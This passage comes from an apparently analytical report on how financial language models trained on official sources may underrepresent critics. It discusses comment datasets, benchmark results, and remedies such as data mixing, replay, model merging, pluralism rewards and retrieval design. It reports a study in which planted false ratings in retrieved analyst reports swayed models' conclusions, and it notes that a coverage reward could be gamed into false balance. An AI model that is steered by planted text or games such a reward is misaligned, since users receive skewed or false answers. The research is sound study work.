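| Banks would use the freed capital for riskier business or pay it to shareholders, which would not help the Treasury market. | Requirements for the parent groups stay near their present level, so payouts would not change materially. The main purpose is to make the leverage ratio a backstop to other capital requirements. |
| Less capital in the banks themselves would make failures more likely and put the deposit insurance fund at risk. | The requirement for these banks does fall, but their parent groups must still support them, including in times of stress. |
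| Tying the buffer to a measure of risk undermines a ratio that is meant to be simple and ignore risk. | Banking groups that pose the greatest risk to the financial system should face stricter requirements, and the method matches the international standard. |

A model trained on this document would encounter serious objections to the policy, but in the regulators' paraphrase, without the critics' names, and usually with a rebuttal. The overview of the comments uses "stated" four times for supporters and "asserted" three times for opponents. The later discussion uses both verbs for both sides, so the difference may be accidental, but a similar pattern across thousands of rules could train a model to present opponents' claims as more doubtful than supporters'.

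The regulators' main change to their draft was the 1 percent limit on the buffer, an idea that came from commenters who already supported the proposal. The OCC also dropped a change that one commenter had opposed, but the decision affects no bank at present.

### How DOCKET links comments to rules

The original comments preserve the critics' own wording, but someone has to match them to the provisions they criticize. *DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026) did this on a large scale, collecting 42.3 million comments from 2016 to 2026 from 16 federal sources. Most agencies use the shared website Regulations.gov, but the SEC, the FDIC, the Federal Reserve and several others run their own comment systems, which required separate collection software. The collection is less broad than the total suggests, because 30.6 million of the comments went to the Federal Communications Commission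 (FCC), about 25 million of them in a single 2017 dispute over internet regulation.

About 71 percent of the 11.7 million comments from Regulations.gov had text that the software could use. Most of the rest were empty records or had their content in attachments. These unused comments may include some of the best-argued criticism, since organizations often attach a long letter as a PDF, but the team does not report who wrote the comments.

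Language models then extracted provisions, such as single obligations, bans or exceptions, from the rules. They also extracted 13.6 million single-point claims from the comments and about 94,000 agency responses from the final rules. To link a claim to a provision, the software retrieved candidates with similar meaning, a second model discarded unlikely pairs, and GPT-5-mini made the final decision.

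At first, that final step discarded dissent because GPT-5-mini tended to treat two texts as unrelated when they took opposite positions on the same point. It agreed with a reference set of 274 pairs only 67 percent of the time. Agreement rose to 96 percent after the team told the model that opposing a point counts as addressing it. Someone developing a financial model could easily make the same mistake when using a language model to select "relevant" criticism.

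Agencies agreed with 25 percent of the comments they answered, partly agreed with 11 percent and disagreed with 35 percent. The team also examined 1,000 comments on provisions that agencies had changed or added, and judged that 13.8 percent had supplied wording for the final rule. Some final rules therefore include text from outside the agency, though not necessarily from its critics.

DOCKET's coverage of finance is still thin. It includes 34,761 comments to the SEC and 5,784 to the FDIC, but the team has not yet matched them to provisions. The team reports counts for 44 agencies, which do not include the Federal Reserve or the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB). Of the agencies with matched comments, the Internal Revenue Service and the Treasury are the closest to finance.

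### Which objections models reproduce

Spangher and colleagues used 558 of the rulemakings to test five general models. They gave each model the provisions of a proposed rule and had it list the comments the public was likely to submit. The test therefore measures how well a model predicts other people's objections, which may differ from the opinions the model would express about the rule.

For each of the model's claims, the software found up to three similar claims from real comments on the same rule. GPT-4o-mini labelled each pair "same," "related," "different" or "opposing," and only "same" counted as a match. Each model's validity and coverage scores come from these matches, with the commenters' claims as the reference set.

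| Model | Validity | Coverage | Coverage with seven roles combined |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o-mini | 20.5% | 27.0% | 53.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 19.6% | 40.4% | 58.7% |
| GPT-5 | 18.1% | 37.8% | 60.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 30.3% | 33.3% | 45.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.1% | 35.1% | – |

Most of the models' unmatched claims addressed subjects that commenters had raised but made different points about them. For the last column, the team asked each model to write as seven kinds of commenter, including a company, a union and an ordinary citizen, and combined the results. Coverage rose mainly because most models wrote several times as many claims. Models were barely more likely to reproduce what unions had argued when asked to write as a union.

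GPT-5's validity rose to 24.7 percent when the team gave it facts from comments on other rules. Spangher and colleagues conclude that the models lack information more than instructions. However, GPT-5's coverage of the debate fell to 28.6 percent in the same test.

The team also measured whose side the models took, using only the pairs in which both claims made a point about the same thing:

$$\text{agreement} = \frac{\text{same}}{\text{same} + \text{opposing}}$$

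| | All | Government | Industry | Individuals | Advocacy groups | Experts | Unions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o-mini | 57% | 68% | 59% | 57% | 56% | 49% | 38% |
| GPT-5-mini | 58% | 65% | 60% | 59% | 55% | 51% | 48% |
| GPT-5 | 66% | 66% | 68% | 63% | 62% | 63% | 61% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 43% | 47% | 44% | 41% | 44% | 42% | 26% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53% | 68% | 55% | 49% | 49% | 40% | 46% |
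| Human commenters | 75% | – | 77% | 86% | 71% | – | – |

Spangher and colleagues summarize this as a lean toward government and industry. "Government" here means public bodies that submitted comments, such as state agencies, not the agency that proposed the rule, so a high figure is not evidence that a model sides with the regulator. The government figures are also imprecise. The 95 percent confidence interval for GPT-5-mini runs from 57 to 74 percent, which includes the model's industry figure.

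The low agreement with unions is clearer for most models, but its cause is uncertain. The prompt asked the models to consider industry, advocacy groups, individuals and legal experts but did not mention unions, and other commenters may disagree with unions just as much. The main text describes the models as worse than people here, while the appendix says they are no more opposed to unions than other commenters are. The appendix is more convincing because the direct comparison with people includes only six pairs involving unions.

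The models did not reproduce one group's claims much more often than another's. The team divided each group's share of the reproduced claims by its share of all claims on the same rules, and the average ratio across the test runs was between 0.97 and 1.04 for every group. The paper's conclusion that models rarely repeat what unions, advocates or individuals wrote is misleading, because the models also missed most of what industry wrote.

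The larger difference was in the kind of objection. Only 5.1 percent of GPT-5-mini's claims opposed a provision outright, compared with 30.4 percent of human claims, and 85.9 percent were requests for a modification, compared with 43.8 percent. About 60 percent of the model's arguments were procedural, for example that a provision was unclear, compared with 16 percent of people's. Arguments from values made up 4.5 percent of the model's arguments and 26.6 percent of people's, and arguments from personal experience made up 0.8 percent and 5.8 percent. If the model treated the leverage rule the same way, its comments might include a request for a clearer definition of the buffer but omit the argument that regulators should not lower the requirement at all. The model also rarely expressed outright support, so it leaned more toward mild amendment than toward the regulator.

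Spangher and colleagues suggest that the legal language of a proposed rule prompts a model to write like the lawyers and agency staff who produce such documents. If so, official wording in a question could narrow an answer even without any special training on official text. They did not test this. They also did not compare a model before and after financial training, so their results show how general models from 2025 or earlier behave before such training, but don't show what training on official text adds.

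Some errors in the benchmark probably lowered the scores. In one printed example, models commented on fuel quotas and credit union advertising as if both belonged to the same proposal. This looks like a processing mistake, and people commenting on the fuel rule would have had no reason to mention credit unions.

### Who comments on financial rules

Individuals wrote about 7.7 million of the usable comments in DOCKET, compared with 164,000 from industry and 5,500 from unions. The number of comments can vary widely between financial rules. The leverage rule drew about 40, while Goodwin's *Nearly 14,000 Voices Weigh In* (2025), a law firm article, counts 13,989 on the CFPB's plan to reconsider its rules for sharing customers' bank data. The public may care more about access to its own accounts than about capital buffers, though the buffers could matter more in a crisis.

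*Inequality in Administrative Democracy* (Carpenter, Dagonel and colleagues, 2024) analyzed over 260,000 comments on rules that followed the 2008 financial crisis and found that wealthier organizations were more likely to take part and more successful in changing the rules. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Who Really Shapes SEC Rules?* reports a similar pattern at the SEC, where firms, large investors and professional associations more often saw their preferences in the published text. The researchers do not call this proof that industry controls the agency, which may have had good reasons to agree.

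Comments also capture only part of the lobbying. Libgober (2020), in *Meetings, Comments, and the Distributive Politics of Rulemaking*, points out that regulated companies use both public comments and private meetings with regulators more than other groups do. A dataset of comments can miss what the companies argued in those meetings.

Consumer groups can produce large numbers of comments too. Public Citizen (2020), a consumer advocacy organization, told Congress that it had invited its members to comment on the Volcker Rule, which restricts banks' trading for their own profit. Such campaigns often supply a text for people to copy. DOCKET groups near-identical comments and extracts claims from only one comment in each group. Its largest group has about 98,000 copies.

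This grouping greatly changes the apparent balance of opinion. Suppose 50,000 consumers send the same letter and 30 banks each write their own. Consumer letters make up 99.9 percent of the total before grouping and about 3 percent (1 in 31) afterward. Neither figure measures public opinion. Grouping works well for listing distinct views, but if a developer then samples training text in proportion to the remaining letters, almost all of it will come from banks.

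Grouping also fails when a campaign rewords each letter. Spangher and colleagues did not try to identify comments written by AI. *fcc-comments* is a dataset from the 2017 internet dispute, and its creators warn of fake comments designed to imitate ordinary citizens.

A corpus of comments could therefore replace a regulator's framing with that of the companies it regulates. It could even strengthen the regulator's framing, since most of the banking industry supported the leverage rule. Developers would need to check who wrote each comment and which side it took.

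Some important disputes would be largely missing. The Federal Reserve does not put its interest-rate decisions or bond purchases through notice and comment, so the record contains little direct argument about whether quantitative easing worked. DOCKET also covers only US federal rules, so the developer of a Japanese model would need a separate collection. That collection's value would depend on whether ministries published the comments in full. If they published only summaries, the critics' arguments would again reach the model in the ministries' words.

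## Data mixing and other ways to widen a model's viewpoints

A builder who wants a financial model to mention critics can change the training data, the training goal, the finished weights, or the documents the model reads when it answers. No known study has tested any of these methods on a financial model trained on official sources. The evidence comes from political text, general chat models and financial exams, so any benefit to a model tuned on JaFIn is an inference.

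### Adding text from outside government

The obvious remedy is to add writing by people who do not work for the institutions, such as academic papers, consumer groups' submissions, newspaper columns and opposition speeches in parliament.

JaFIn has 1,261 samples from public bodies and 229 from Wikipedia. To lower the official share to *t*, a builder needs *n* new non-official samples:

$$n = 1261\left(\frac{1}{t} - 1\right) - 229$$

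For a share of 50 percent, *n* is 1,032. Tanabe and colleagues compiled JaFIn's 1,490 samples by hand, so adding that many would take roughly 70 percent as much work as the original set, and any newspaper text would need licences.

The subjects of the new samples matter more than their number. JaFIn's Wikipedia samples cover only investment and health insurance. Adding 1,032 more on those subjects would make the dataset look balanced but add nothing on monetary policy. Matching the Bank of Japan's 194 samples with 194 from outsiders on the same subjects would take less than a fifth of the work.

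| Official share of | JaFIn now | With 1,032 samples on investment and insurance | With 194 samples on the Bank of Japan's subjects |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| The whole dataset | 84.6% | 50% | 74.9% |
| The Bank of Japan's subjects | 100% | 100% | 50% |

Even the 194 samples might not widen the model's viewpoints. An outsider's explanation of how the central bank processes payments counts as non-official but has no bearing on whether its bond purchases worked, and an economist who agrees with the bank adds no objection. Builders therefore have to check balance question by question. They would list the contested questions, then look up which views the training data contain on each. Most of JaFIn's pension samples would not need this check, because they explain rules.

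Where critics' views appear in the training data also matters. Suppose half the training answers to "Did the bond purchases work?" give the bank's view and half give a critic's. A model that fits this data perfectly gives each view half the time, so every user still reads only one side. Adding a separate question, such as "What do critics say about the purchases?", probably teaches the model to list objections only when asked. Putting both views in the same answer is safer, although this conclusion is based on how instruction tuning works, not on an experiment.

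Ceron and colleagues found that models' stances closely match their training data, but left the effect of changing that data to future work. Graham and colleagues tested one such change. They retrained their left-leaning and right-leaning economics models after mixing 200 neutral answers about programming, productivity and everyday tasks into each set of 200 economics answers.

The left-leaning model's average shift on the ten other subjects fell from 0.20 to 0.10 but was still significant in each. The right-leaning model kept a significant shift only on the environment and science. Both models trained on every economics answer as often as before, so the neutral text must have counteracted part of the effect. Graham and colleagues think the right-leaning shift was easier to reduce because it went against the original model's left-leaning tendency.

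If they are correct, dilution with neutral text will work worst where it is most needed, because a base model that already describes monetary policy much as a central bank would is likely to retain any further skew in that direction. Neutral text also contains no objections to bond purchases, so it can reduce the skew but cannot teach a model arguments missing from its training data.

### Replaying general text

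Replay mixes general text, like the text the base model first learned from, into later training. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) describes it as the most widely used defence against catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses earlier abilities as it learns new material. General web text includes arguments from critics of ministries and central banks, so replay might also keep a model from forgetting those arguments.

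Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, found that mixing general text into specialised training can help a model learn the target subject, although builders may worry that it will dilute the financial training. They trained small models (150 million parameters) on web text and then on 4 million tokens from a target subject, with or without replaying some of the web text. With the best amount of replay, the models learned as much about following instructions as they would have from 1.87 times as much target data without replay. The figure was 1.49 for mathematics and 1.09 for computer code.

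Replay also raised Llama 3.1 8B's success at navigating websites by up to 4.5 percent and its accuracy on questions in Basque by 2 percent. It helped most when the base model had seen little of the target subject, as may well be the case with Japanese financial text.

The cost is computing time. If a fraction ρ of the training steps use general text, the total number of steps grows by a factor of

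$$\frac{1}{1-\rho}$$

so a half-and-half mix takes twice as long. That is affordable for a dataset as small as JaFIn, but less so for continued pretraining on hundreds of millions of tokens.

Kotha and Liang did not measure viewpoint. Ordinary web text has the same weakness as the 1,032 extra samples, since very little of it is about monetary policy. A builder could instead replay only the general text that covers contested financial subjects. Okochi and colleagues showed that this kind of selection is possible in Japanese when they built their pretraining corpus by running a finance classifier and a quality filter over public collections such as Common Crawl. But a quality filter might score a ministry's tidy pages above a critic's blog, so the builder would need to check whose writing it keeps.

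Many companies do not release the text they used to train their base models. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) reports that text generated by the model itself can replace the original training text without loss of performance. This suggests an easy precaution for builders of financial models, who could ask the base model their list of contested questions before training, save its answers and mix them into the official text. At best, the model would keep the range of views it started with, including any gaps.

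A stable benchmark average is not reliable evidence that replay has worked. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* cites research from 2025 in which models forgot many individual examples while their overall accuracy barely changed. A model could forget the main objections to a policy in the same way, with little change in its exam scores.

### Merging models

Merging combines the weights of models that share the same base model, without further training. Hirano and Imajo used it to make their Bank of Japan-trained model answer questions. A general instruction-tuned version of the same base model already existed, so they added the difference that instruction tuning had made:

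$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta_{\text{finance}} + (\theta_{\text{chat}} - \theta_{\text{base}})$$

Each θ stands for all the weights of one model. If a weight is 0.50 in the base model, 0.53 after financial training and 0.46 in the chat version, the merged model gets 0.53 − 0.04 = 0.49. With this method, Hirano and Imajo did not need to write any financial questions and answers.

On a Japanese test of free-form financial answers, the merged model scored 2.58 out of 10, compared with 0.19 for the financial model before merging and 0.03 for the general chat version. The chat version is a poor comparison because it gave no answer to one of the sample questions. Financial training added almost nothing on the exam-style tests, where the merged model scored 49.39 percent and the chat version 49.10 percent.

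Hirano and Imajo did not set out to preserve the general model's range of views, and their formula gives little reason to expect that it would. Rearranging it gives

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} - \theta_{\text{chat}} = \theta_{\text{finance}} - \theta_{\text{base}}$$

The merged model is the general chat model plus the full weight change from financial training. If training on the Bank of Japan's speeches shifted the weights toward the bank's judgments, the merge keeps all of that shift. The chat model's instruction tuning might still make the answers more balanced, since general chat data can teach a model to avoid taking sides.

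Merging a financial model back into its own base model is more promising, because it shrinks the financial change:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta_{\text{base}} + \lambda\,(\theta_{\text{finance}} - \theta_{\text{base}})$$

A merged model with a λ of 0.7 keeps 70 percent of the change that financial training made to each weight. Ueda, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Merging Continual Pretraining Models for Domain-Specialized LLMs*, using an English financial model built on Llama 3 8B. The base model averaged 24.88 on 18 financial tasks, the financial model 35.89 and the merged model 36.50. They chose 0.7 because it scored best of nine values, so the small gain over the financial model may partly reflect that choice. Still, undoing 30 percent of the change did no visible harm to the model's financial ability.

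Adding a mathematics model raised the score to 38.92, but then adding a Japanese model lowered it to 37.82. With another merging method, adding the Japanese model cut the score from 38.39 to 31.56. Builders therefore cannot count on adding every missing ability or viewpoint by merging in another model.

Ueda and colleagues conclude that merging with the base model recovers general knowledge lost in financial training. However, they tested the model on 18 tasks, all financial, and acknowledge that they did not evaluate general language abilities. Kapusuzoglu, Chakraborty and colleagues at the bank Capital One did measure these abilities in *SPEAR-MM* (2025), after restoring or freezing selected layers of a financial version of Llama 3.1 8B. The model kept 91.2 percent of its general capabilities, compared with 69.7 percent after ordinary continued pretraining. It also kept 94 percent of the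 gains from financial training.

"General capabilities" there means performance on benchmarks, not the range of views in an answer. Researchers could test that range with little compute by merging one financial model with its base at several values of λ and measuring how well each merged model covers favorable and critical views. Merging would be useful if it restored the critical views before the financial knowledge faded. If both changed at the same rate, a builder could regain critical views only by giving up financial knowledge.

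### Rewarding answers that cover more views

A developer can aim directly for a range of viewpoints instead of relying on the training text to contain the right balance. In an early example, *Modular Pluralism* (2024), Feng, Sorensen and colleagues fine-tuned six copies of a 7-billion-parameter model, each on left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning news or social media. Each "community" model commented on the user's question, and a larger model combined the comments into one answer. This raised coverage of the values in a reference set by 68.5 percent on average. The operator has to run seven models for every answer, but can add a model for a missing community without retraining the main one.

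Later systems apply the idea to other fields. Wu and Bodhwani list Cultural Palette, which combines cultural viewpoints, and a system for healthcare that assigns models different roles. Demographic Pluralism, a method from 2026, asks a single model to answer from the perspectives of different groups. No title in the survey's reference list mentions finance.

A financial version might combine models trained on text from a ministry, banks, unions and consumer groups. Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026) provide some support for this in *Narrowing the Horizon*, which found that specialised models can help preserve a broader range of perspectives in debates over climate change. But as Wu and Bodhwani point out, no weighting of the models can recover a perspective missing from all of them.

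Fu and colleagues replaced the group of models with a single one trained by reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to each prompt, a program scores them, and training makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely. The reward is

$$R = R_{\text{coverage}} + R_{\text{uniqueness}} + R_{\text{format}}$$

with maximums of 1.5, 0.3 and 0.2. An answer that covers at least 80 percent of the reference views gets the full 1.5. Uniqueness is the share of the answer's views that are distinct from one another. Without that term, the model learned to write longer and longer answers to raise its coverage.

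The reference views come from ValuePrism, a collection of social situations. A language model wrote the values, rights and duties relevant to each situation, and people then assessed them. Fu and colleagues removed duplicates and added new views where too few remained, leaving 30,781 situations with at least five views each. They trained four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, first on 16,000 example answers and then with the reward on 12,000 situations.

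| Model | Score on the team's own test | Score on the adjusted OvertonBench |
|---|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-8B, asked for several perspectives | 27.3 | 0.337 |
| Qwen3-8B, after training | 47.2 | 0.428 |
| Six community models and a summariser | 39.2 | 0.389 |
| GPT-5.4, asked for several perspectives | 39.2 | 0.441 |

The team's own test favors the trained models because its situations and reference views come from the same dataset as the training material. On the outside benchmark, training helped Qwen3-8B considerably, but GPT-5.4 did slightly better with only an instruction. A bank that uses a strong general model should probably try asking it for several views before paying for special training.

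Fu and colleagues also changed the instructions for the model that predicts people's ratings in OvertonBench's automatic version. They found that the original instructions often favored answers that took one side, so they told the model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to look instead for at least one clear perspective that matched the person's opinion. This suits a test of coverage, but it makes it easier for any answer that lists many views to score highly. The results therefore cannot be compared with the human-rated scores of earlier models.

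The reward also doesn't penalize unsupported views. In the invented bond-purchase example, the second answer has a validity of only 0.5, but it would still get the full 1.5 for coverage and, if all eight of its views were distinct, the full 0.3 for uniqueness. Training on this reward could therefore encourage false balance. Subtracting points for views outside the reference set would help only if the set already included every serious argument.

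To use the method in finance, a builder would need reference views on hundreds of contested financial questions, written by people outside the institutions. The builder would also have to make sure the model still gave a plain answer when asked about a pension age. Fu and colleagues used eight high-end graphics processors to train their largest model.

The order of training may also matter. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) fine-tuned models toward one side of disagreements over cultural values and tested them throughout training. The models increasingly expressed the favored side in ordinary use. They also got worse at recognizing the other side and presenting it faithfully when asked. If official text has a similar effect, a financial model asked for the critics' case will give a weaker version than the base model would have.

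Dierking and colleagues propose a different goal, which keeps the quality of answers high while fixing how often each stance appears:

$$\max\; \mathbb{E}[r] \quad \text{subject to} \quad P(\text{stance}) = q(\text{stance})$$

Here *r* is the reward for a good answer and *q* is the chosen distribution of stances. Someone has to choose *q*, and for a disputed monetary policy that choice is also disputed.

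### Choosing what the model reads

Retrieval is the easiest remedy to apply, but adding critics to the document collection does not guarantee that the system will select them. Suppose 84.6 percent of the relevant passages are official, the same share as in JaFIn, and the system picks five at random. The chance that all five are official is

$$0.846^5 \approx 0.43$$

Real systems choose the passages whose wording is closest to the question's, which may favor official text even more if users repeat official terms. An operator can avoid this by reserving places for each type of source, for example two passages from public bodies, two from academic work and one from the press or a consumer group. For questions about rules, the system should still use only the official source, because mixing opposing sources made models less accurate on settled facts in the test with state media.

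Retrieved text can also bring in a new skew. Hu and Zhao (2026), in *Fin-Bias*, gave 19 models 8,868 analysts' reports on companies and asked each model for its own rating of the company's stock (bullish, neutral or bearish). The reports averaged about 4,000 tokens and gave the analyst's rating in the first sentence. GPT-5 agreed with the analyst 94.6 percent of the time when that sentence was included and 87.4 percent of the time when it was left out.

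Hu and Zhao then replaced the rating with a false one that could contradict the rest of the report. GPT-5 gave the false rating 33.5 percent of the time. It had disagreed with the analyst in only 12.6 percent of the reports without a rating, so chance cannot explain most of its agreement with the false ratings. Across all the models, the rate of agreement with the false rating ranged from 11 to 60 percent. Hu and Zhao put the average at about 30 percent, although the figures in their table average 38. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be harder to mislead.

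A single sentence in a long document can therefore change a model's conclusion. A system that retrieved brokers' reports to balance a ministry's pages might reproduce the brokers' outlook instead. In this collection, 72 percent of the analysts' ratings were bullish and only 0.3 percent were bearish.

Hu and Zhao's remedy was to delete every sentence that contained a strongly subjective word. GPT-4's accuracy at predicting stock returns rose from 33.9 to 35.9 percent and GPT-5's from 33.6 to 34.2. Both results are weak, since a model that always answered "neutral" would have been right 40 percent of the time. On policy questions, the filter could make viewpoint skew worse. Ministries tend to write in an even tone, so the filter would keep their framing but delete a critic's sentence calling a policy "reckless".

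Naming the source is a better safeguard for the user. "A primary surplus is necessary" presents a judgment as fact, while "the Ministry of Finance says a primary surplus is necessary" tells the user whose judgment it is. In a retrieval system, the operator can attach the author's name to each passage and instruct the model to repeat it. Builders could also add the name to training answers. JaFIn's team recorded the source of each sample, so a short program could put "According to the Ministry of Finance" before the ministry's explanations.

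The answer itself has to name the source. Hu and Zhao told the models in the prompt that they were reading an analyst's report and asked for their own rating, yet many still repeated the analyst's. Attribution also doesn't add missing views, since an answer can correctly credit five statements to the ministry and still leave out every critic. But it takes only a few words and is useful even when nobody disagrees. A taxpayer who reads that a gift tax rule comes from the National Tax Agency knows where to check whether it has changed.
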